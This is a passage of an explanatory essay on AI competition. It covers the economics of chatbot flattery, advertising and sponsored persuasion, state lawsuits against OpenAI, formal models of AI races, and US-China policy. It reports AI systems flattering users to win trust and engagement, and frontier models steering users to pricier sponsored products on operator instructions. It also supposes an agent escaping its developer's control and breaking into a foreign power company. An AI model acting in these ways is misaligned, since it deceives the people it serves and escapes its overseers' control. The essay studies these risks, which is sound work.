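Economists have asked the same question about newspapers, and two well-known models give different answers. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant their stories. When readers share a belief, competition makes newspapers cheaper, but they all slant towards that belief. When readers disagree, rival newspapers divide the audience between them and take more extreme positions, though a reader who follows all of them could still form an unbiased picture. The paper concludes that accuracy depends more on the variety of readers' beliefs than on competition itself.

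*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) assumes instead that readers want the truth but can't tell which sources are good. Readers trust a source less when it contradicts what they already believe, so even a source that cares only about its reputation has an incentive to agree with them. Competition can reduce this bias, because a rival's report may reveal which source was right.

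We can apply this idea to chatbots with some invented numbers. Suppose half of all chatbots are good, meaning they are always right, and the rest are right half the time. A user is 80% sure of something that is in fact false. If the chatbot agrees, the user's confidence that it is good rises from 50% to 62%. If it disagrees, that confidence falls to 29%. If the truth later comes out, the user's confidence rises to 67% if the chatbot was right and drops to zero if it was wrong. A developer that cares only about its reputation therefore does better by correcting the user than by agreeing only if the truth has at least a 33% chance of coming out.

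That condition often holds for code, which fails if it is wrong, and for businesses that test what they buy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were also more likely to want a chatbot's help when a task had a correct answer, so part of the demand is for accuracy. The condition rarely holds for personal advice. Someone who skips an apology because a chatbot took their side may never learn that apologizing would have saved the friendship.

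Chatbots also lack two of the safeguards that newspapers have. A newspaper prints one version for everybody, so papers with different readers slant their coverage in different directions, and a careful reader can compare them. A chatbot can slant its answers to suit each user, so someone who consults three chatbots may get the same flattering answer from all of them. Rivals can also read and refute a newspaper's stories, but a chatbot's answers are private.

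### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans. By the end of August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is still less than $1 per weekly user, but Axios (2026) reported that the advertising company WPP Media expects advertising in generative AI to reach $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030.

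Advertising gives developers a stronger reason to compete for attention than subscriptions do, because a longer conversation brings more chances to earn money from ads. A subscriber pays the same price however long a conversation lasts, and each answer uses computing power that the developer has to pay for.

OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers. The company labels ads, displays them separately, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system selects the ads and another writes the replies.

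In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that this separation matters a great deal. They randomly designated a fifth of the books in a real catalogue as "sponsored", let 2,012 people choose an e-book from it, and then asked them which books the system had promoted. The last column shows how accurate their answers were, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no promotion.

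| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

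Placement alone had little effect in a search engine or a chatbot, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels made no statistically significant difference. OpenAI's current design is closest to the placement versions and probably has even less effect, because its advertisements appear outside the answer. The danger is that a developer short of money will let advertisers influence the answer itself. Few users would notice, so the fear of losing their trust might not prevent it. OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, but does not explain what that means.

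Models seem to follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 frontier models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the operator. Users can defend themselves by asking for a comparison table. Across ten open-source models, the most effective request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47.

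### The states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts under consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled the public about the chatbot's safety. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that prosecutors blamed a reckless pursuit of profit. The states want penalties, damages and court orders requiring OpenAI to change ChatGPT.

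OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also called for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in calling for this, but an order that made only ChatGPT less agreeable could send some users to a more agreeable rival.

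The states still have to prove their allegations. OpenAI maintains that it did not intend the flattery of April 2025, which its own rules discouraged. Internal test results could help settle whether the company knew that agreeable answers increased usage and kept them for that reason.

### Owners, governments and public knowledge

Owners and governments can also shape a chatbot's answers for reasons other than pleasing users. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Two months later, users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on disputed topics. In China, rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models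 often refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

Competition gives users some protection against an owner who slants a chatbot's answers, because they can switch to another chatbot once they notice. It protects them much less when a government imposes the same slant on every developer in the country.

*AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) warns that AI systems may increasingly determine what people believe and what they consider worth their attention. These systems learn from records of the past, and increasingly from text written by other AI systems, so they may miss what people know or want but have not yet expressed. This is a prediction rather than a measured effect. Shared errors are a concern even if every developer is honest. If three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000. If they learned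 the same mistakes from the same text, all three could be wrong as often as one case in ten.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots bring people's decisions closer together, which helps when the chatbots are right. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. But if a few widely used models were wrong about the same thing, they could draw many people towards the same mistake, and fewer people would be able to point it out.

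## Does knowing more about rivals slow a race or speed it up?

Knowing more about rivals can slow a race or speed it up. A developer may test more if it learns that its closest rival is far behind, but it has a reason to test less if the rival is nearly level. In the best-known formal model of an AI race, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. That result depends on how hostile the competitors are and how much luck is involved, and it covers only information about capability.

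### A race in which ignorance is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

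A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Even two companies on friendly terms could have a high e if the winner would take the whole market.

Suppose two teams race with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning. By cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9, a team would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10% risk of disaster to the half of races it would have won anyway, which would cancel the gain. Neither team benefits from cutting safety, so both choose complete safety.

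If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A weak team will rarely win, so it loses little by making a win more dangerous, while a strong team can expect to win without taking such risks.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to consider what its rival could do by abandoning precautions. It chooses a safety level just low enough to make that pointless, equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a capability of 1.2 would choose a safety level of 0.6 if it knew nothing about its rival. If it knew the rival's capability was 1.0, it would choose 0.2 and accept an 80% chance of disaster. If it knew the rival's capability was only 0.2, it would choose complete safety.

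Knowing a rival's capability therefore makes the leader more careful against a weak rival and more reckless against a strong one. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas and averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 1, µ = 1 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% |
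| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

In the first column, knowing everyone's capability is most dangerous because close races are common. Two random teams are less than 1 apart in capability 75% of the time, and the leader then gives up some safety. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is even weaker. In the last column, enmity is lower, so a smaller lead is enough for complete safety, and knowing each other's capability is safer than knowing only their own.

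The finding that teams are safest when they don't know their own capability has little practical use today, because developers constantly measure their own models. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were nearly this uninformed, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The practical question now is whether developers should also know each other's capabilities, and no general answer follows from the 2013 model.

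Reducing enmity lowers the risk whatever the teams know. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a pledge by each firm to give part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. If the pledge covers half the profit, and every firm values those causes as highly as its own earnings, enmity falls by half. For two firms with µ = 1 that know each other's capabilities, that would cut the risk from 67% to 42%. The paper also finds that firms rarely want to abandon the pledge once they learn who is ahead, though nothing in the model guarantees that a very powerful winner would pay.

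### When luck decides part of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. That assumption makes a close rival especially threatening. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax it. Two states with fixed capabilities compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each again gives up some performance for safety. If their performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

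e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model.

More decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous because cutting safety is more likely to bring victory. It is safer for states to know each other's capabilities when luck matters a good deal, but secrecy is safer once a race is decisive enough. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6.

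In a decisive race, where luck matters little, two states that know they are level have the most to gain from a small advantage. When luck matters more, that advantage is worth less, and both states quickly become more careful. Under secrecy, much of the danger comes from weak states that take risks to compensate, and these states respond more slowly to a change in how much luck matters.

Secrecy may not help much even in a very decisive race. With the same enmity and µ, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give a risk of about 49% whether teams know only their own capability or everyone's.

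It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the estimates were much closer together, and the United States could forecast when it would have a weapon. AI developers can already predict fairly well that more computing power will produce a better model, which suggests the race is highly decisive. But the lead changed hands several times in autumn 2026, so being slightly ahead does not seem to have secured a lasting advantage.

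Revealing a wide gap can also fail to slow a race if the weaker side is hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a lagging state that must decide whether to use a risky technology before making it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the wider result as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

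### Racing against a rival who is not close

These models assume that competitors' beliefs about each other's capabilities are correct, or at least right on average. Real competitors can be badly wrong. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the "missile gap" was in its own favour, since it had about 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

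Emery-Xu and colleagues take this as a case in which openness might have prevented a dangerous race. The history supports them only in part. President Eisenhower doubted the Air Force's figures at the time, so not everyone shared the error. More importantly, the United States had over 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, and it built nearly all of them after learning of the error. In his 1980 history *Politics and Force Levels*, Desmond Ball attributes the size of the Kennedy administration's missile programme largely to political bargaining in Washington. A false belief helped start the build-up, but the programme had gained other supporters by the time the government corrected it.

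The first atomic bomb followed a similar course. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support research on the bomb, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project went on taking risks after Germany's defeat was clear.

The missile gap also shows why a rival's own statements may not help. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate his missile force. Satellite photographs were useful because he could not easily fake what they showed. An AI developer that is raising money has a similar reason to seem further ahead than it is, and it can do this by, for example, publishing selective benchmark scores, as described earlier.

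People who want money for a race can also exaggerate a rival's progress. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Underestimating a rival can slow a race until the rival's progress becomes known. Before October 1957, Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority because he did not realize how far the Soviet Union had got. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, revealed that progress and started the space race. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Accurate information about a close rival then made both sides hurry, as *Racing to the Precipice* would predict.

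### Can talk of a race start one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separate the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. They accept that companies were already competing for scarce researchers and that states had announced ambitious goals. But they worry that describing AI development as a race for dominance can make governments and companies more suspicious and less willing to cooperate, and so bring about such a race. They suggest presenting AI as a field in which countries can share the benefits. Some later researchers have followed their advice on language. Bova and colleagues, for instance, mostly write "competition" instead of "race".

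The two-firm example from earlier shows when talk could have this effect. A firm that would lose 200 in a disaster prefers to be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to be careful too. If speeches and headlines lower its estimate from 60% to 30%, it will go fast. Its rival then goes fast in response, so the prediction comes true. But a firm that would lose only 50 goes fast whatever it hears. The argument therefore matters most for competitors that would hold back if they trusted each other.

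In later work with colleagues at Transformer, a publication about AI policy, Ó hÉigeartaigh applies the argument to the United States and China. He calls it a "dangerous fiction" that both are racing for a decisive lead. Transformer reports that China's main national plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's computing power, a step that a serious state effort to build AGI would require.

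This evidence is useful but incomplete. A published plan can leave out a secret programme. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its biological weapons work in towns that did not appear on most maps. Pooling computing power would be harder to hide, so its absence is the better evidence. We can infer little about Chinese companies from either point. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, although their companies have much less money for it than their American rivals.

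There is also some evidence that talk of a race has political effects. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". A 2025 US government plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said that it made it harder to argue for safety rules in China. These examples show how people use the idea of a race, but not that it made any developer build faster, which would be much harder to establish. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays by a group of British experts, who argue that the idea can be self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate.

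The main counterargument is that denying a real race is also harmful. Dario Amodei has warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. If he is right, a government that dismissed the race as fiction would repeat Eisenhower's mistake about satellites, with more at stake.

The firm that would lose 200 in a disaster has an expected payoff 12 lower if it wrongly trusts a fast rival. If it wrongly suspects a careful rival, its expected payoff is 18 lower, or 50 lower if that rival then copies it. Wrongly suspecting a rival is the worse mistake here, though other numbers could reverse that.

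Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask who is racing and for what. RAND describes five national races: to build AGI, to gain military power from AI, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the world market for it, and to manage its large-scale risks. China may be trying hard to adopt AI across its economy while showing little interest in building AGI. The race among American companies is much better documented, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have safety policies that take their rivals' conduct into account. Showing that the US government misjudges China's aims would not remove the pressure these companies put on each other.

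### What to disclose, and to whom

*Racing to the Precipice* and the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues concern information about capability. Developers can also disclose their safety practices and their plans, and each kind of information affects a race differently.

**Capability.** A race can speed up when developers learn that a rival is close, and slow down when they learn that it is far behind. A public ranking does both. OpenAI and Google can see from it that they are nearly level with Anthropic, and all three can see that most of their Chinese rivals are months behind. It may be worth keeping precise scores from close competitors, while a credible report of a wide gap, like the British and American assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, seems more likely to help.

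**Safety practices.** A firm with a moderate fear of disaster wants to do whatever its rival does, so it can more easily be careful when it has proof that the rival tests its models properly. Proof that the rival tests poorly gives the firm an excuse to cut its own tests. Players in the online experiment described earlier may have reacted to unsafe rivals this way. Disclosing safety practices therefore helps most when the practices are good, or when someone can make a careless developer improve them.

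Two firms that agree to go slowly each need to know if the other speeds up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm can hide its newest models until it releases them. The longer a firm hides a model, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is for both firms to keep going slowly.

We can calculate how much secrecy it takes to break restraint. In the earlier example, restraint first becomes possible at a danger of 0.5. If firms discount future profits at a rate of 1.1, then at a danger of 0.6 restraint fails when a firm can race in secret for long enough to raise its profits by more than 41% before its rival's response reaches the market. At a danger of 0.9, the firm would have to raise its profits more than ninefold in that time. Close monitoring is most needed when the danger is moderate, because firms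 then have less reason of their own to hold back. Embedded evaluators could help rivals respond sooner by reporting on models that a company has not yet released.

Learning sooner what a rival is doing can also do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that must each decide when to stop developing for good, without knowing whether the other is the kind of firm that would ever stop. Both race until disaster if trust is low, and almost always stop if it is high. At trust levels in between, either outcome is possible, and faster monitoring can at first make things worse. A firm that would soon learn of its rival's decision loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Monitoring makes stopping safe again only once it is fast enough.

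A single disclosure can both warn of a danger and reveal a developer's progress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it began helping defenders to fix them. Competitors also learned from the warning what Anthropic could now build. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding (2026) notes in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's schedule. Firmer evidence that news of progress can prompt a rival to act comes from OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, which the company began after hearing a rumour.

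Ding models a developer that has found proof of a dangerous capability and can publish it as a warning or stay silent. Publishing helps defenders but may lead a rival to speed up, which hurts an advanced developer most. In his numerical example, 18% of advanced developers with such proof publish it, compared with 28% of the others. A rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. The warnings still slightly reduce the risk of an accident because defenders act on them. But if a government pays developers too much for publishing, rivals speed up after every warning and the risk rises.

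When developers can also warn defenders confidentially, rivals speed up after only 8% of public warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much as it does without that option. If rivals sped up more often, all advanced developers would report confidentially, and the only public warnings left would come from developers not worth chasing. These figures come from invented inputs, but the mechanism is plausible wherever a small group can fix the problem.

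A confidential channel is less suitable when the remedy needs public support, as a new law does, because voters can't ask for protection from a danger they don't know about. A software company, by contrast, can fix a flaw that only it knows about. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing already encourages secrecy and makes an informed public debate about the risks harder.

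## How do governments race, apart from weapons?

Governments compete over AI for economic growth, for the chips and electricity that AI needs, for scientific standing, and for influence over the technology that other countries use. They compete mostly through companies, by paying them, loosening the rules they must follow, or cutting off their foreign rivals' supplies. Being first gives a country an advantage in some of these areas but makes little difference in others.

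### What a country can win

Higher productivity is probably the largest benefit countries can get from AI, but it gives them little reason to race. A French hospital that uses AI to cut its paperwork saves about as much time whether the model comes from Paris or California, and hospitals elsewhere lose nothing as a result. A country that adopts AI two years late loses two years of gains, which could be a lot of money, but it can still catch up.

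Governments compete for scarce AI chips, which they can deny to rivals. US companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026). China's advantage is electricity. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly a third of total US capacity.

Being early also helps a country win foreign customers and set technical standards, because switching later is expensive. Once another country's banks and ministries have built their software around one supplier's chips and models, a newcomer has to persuade them to rebuild it. This effect is probably stronger for data centres than for models, which many customers can swap within days.

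Countries gain scientific standing mainly by being first to a discovery, as individual researchers do. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects government supercomputers and scientific data with AI. The US Energy Department aims to use it to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

### What the United States, China and Europe are doing

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025. The plan contained over 90 federal actions, including support for exports of American AI (The White House, *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan*, 2025). President Trump had already repealed an order by President Biden that required AI companies to report basic safety information.

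The US bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but in December 2025 Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. Kahl attributes the decision to a belief that such sales earn money and spread American standards without endangering the American lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies have ordered few of these chips while China builds its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

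On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tried to close a gap in the ban that let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

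China's government subsidizes its chip industry and pushes the rest of the economy to use AI. In May 2024 it set up its third state fund for chips, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. China also wants more say over international rules. Three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI.

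The European Union has no AI developer as advanced as the leading American ones, so it is trying to buy the computing power it lacks. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each, and President Macron announced about €110 billion in pledged investment for France. The Commission's €20 billion is less than 3% of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend over two decades. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly to help European companies compete.

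In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) doubts that such spending can make Europe independent. He argues that only the United States and China can secure every layer of AI, from chip factories to models, and that the most other countries can do is choose whom to depend on and negotiate the terms.

### How national rivalry reaches companies

If a company can present its success as its country's success, it can ask for subsidies and lighter rules. In March 2025, OpenAI argued that the freedom to train AI on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. The same year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws ran advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). The argument doesn't always work, though. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

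In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, called the idea of an arms race with China a "critical asset" for American AI companies. It argued that the idea brings them government support, makes demands for accountability look unpatriotic, and could make them seem too important to fail. Opponents of regulation had already used the idea against a federal privacy law and against antitrust bills in 2022. The institute argues that governments have more recently gone beyond leaving companies alone and begun to support them with subsidies, investment and export controls. A few months later, in August 2025, the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion.

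But rivalry between countries also costs some companies money. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle opposed limits on chip exports because they would lose customers. Nvidia has also promoted "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should be able to produce its own AI, which would lead more governments to buy its chips. Whether companies support national rivalry seems to depend on whether it helps their sales, and governments do not always give them what they want.

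The main reply to AI Now is that falling behind harms a country, regardless of who profits from saying so. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, in response to US tariffs in 2025, and that supplies to the United States and other countries fell. A country that relies on a rival for chips or models risks similar restrictions. Bessent makes a different argument, that a lead in AI is America's best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

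The law professors Arbel and Tokson agree that a lead is worth having. But they object that governments weigh industrial leadership against safety when they regulate medicines, chemicals and cars, and that talk of a race leads them to skip this step for AI. The objection is a good one, because however bad falling behind would be, a particular rule might not make a country fall behind. Suppose every American model had to wait 30 days for a government test before release. A seven-month lead over China would shrink to six months and stay there, as long as developers kept working on the next model during the wait.

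### From beating China to testing models

The US government adopted a voluntary version of such a test in June 2026, when Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge how thorough the tests would be.

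The Commerce Department had already signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this a "sharp change" from an approach that put speed first to beat China. The change is real but smaller than that phrase suggests, because the renegotiated agreements were meant to carry out the 2025 plan and Trump still describes beating China as the main thing that matters.

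Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that had found serious flaws in widely used software, appears to have prompted much of the change. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times article, reports that the model alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing. The officials began quietly discussing an emergency channel, an idea the Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in.

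After Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, along with a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Some compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement called it AI.

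The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent then described plans to share testing methods. Bessent said that when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The new restrictions on renting chips had taken effect three days before the meeting. The two governments seem willing to cooperate on accidents while each still tries to hold the other back.

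An incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into another country's power company. Without the channel, that country's government might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. But the channel does not make governments less eager for a lead, and using it could reveal what a country's developers can build. In Ding's model in the last section, confidential warnings helped because they reached defenders without alerting the rival. Here the rival receives the warning, so each government has a reason to stay silent about an incident involving a new capability.

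### The argument from military advantage

Supporters of racing often argue that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, would gain a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If he is right, a country that paused for six months could lose its independence, and almost any risk of moving fast would look small by comparison.

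*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this assumption and argues that it makes racing self-defeating. AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too suddenly for other countries to keep up and could defeat their nuclear deterrents. A rival that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The leading country could avoid this danger only if its rival didn't understand the stakes, the project stayed secret, or the rival thought it could win the race itself.

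Developers would also be most likely to lose control of their AI during a sudden jump in its ability, and an AI that could defeat foreign armies would threaten its own country too. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who commanded it would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather that nobody raced but will race if it expects the other to. In the two-firm example, the firm that would lose 200 in a disaster was in the same position. Countries in this position need a way to verify that their rivals are holding back.

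Katzke and Futerman's argument is most effective against someone who is sure that superintelligence would be decisive. A government that puts the chance at 10% might still think racing worthwhile, and expect no rival to start a war over odds that low. Their warning about a first strike would then be much weaker, although a race would still make loss of control more likely.

Other researchers doubt that any advantage would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. The paper warns that a government could still be quick to attack in a crisis if it mistakenly feared losing those weapons.

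A strategy game gives some idea of how such a crisis might develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players take the roles of governments and AI companies. Companies typically sided with their own country's government, and races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the game was designed to resemble a race and the findings are based on the recollections of three people who ran it.

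Existing military AI gives a large advantage in some tasks, but it is far from complete dominance. Späth reports that US planners used a system powered partly by Anthropic's Claude to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, a 20-person team with this system had matched the speed of a 2,000-person team from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

That same month, the Defense Department clashed with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The department had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025, and now wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a term meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit, and Anthropic sued.

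The contract was worth at most about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter later that year. The label was a bigger threat, because defence contractors might have had to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own deal within hours, so Anthropic's refusal could limit the military's use of Claude but not its use of AI in general. The dispute shows that a government can treat a developer as a strategic asset and still punish it for setting conditions.

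### Is there one race between countries, or several?

Kahl sees separate contests over advanced models, computing power, global standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and vehicles. He expects "bipolarity", with the United States ahead in the most advanced AI services and China ahead in spreading cheaper models and putting AI into factories. Arbel and Tokson add that these contests have no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race, because a country that builds the best AI model has to build a better one a few months later.

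They also argue that a leader's advances help its rivals advance. OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024 showed that a model could solve harder problems by reasoning longer before answering. OpenAI kept its method secret, but competitors now knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also learn by training on the answers of a leader's model, as described earlier.

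Späth agrees that most countries are not in a race, since they can use good models without building them. But he thinks the United States and China are competing for global dominance, and that being first in models, computing power and talent matters a great deal in that competition. The disagreement is largely about how long a lead lasts and what a country can do with it.

America's average lead of about seven months has not allowed it to dominate China, but the same lead would matter more if AI sped up AI research. If progress ran five times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost three years of progress at today's pace. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent a runaway lead. Past lags are not enough to judge this prediction, because people did most of the research at the time.

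The spread of open-weight models is further evidence against a lasting lead. Because the best of them are only months behind the best closed models, a country without a frontier developer can run nearly the best AI on its own computers. Späth calls this a "rubber-band dynamic" and warns that it may not last, since leading companies are trying harder to prevent copying. The gap that opened on Artificial Analysis' index in late 2026 fits that warning.

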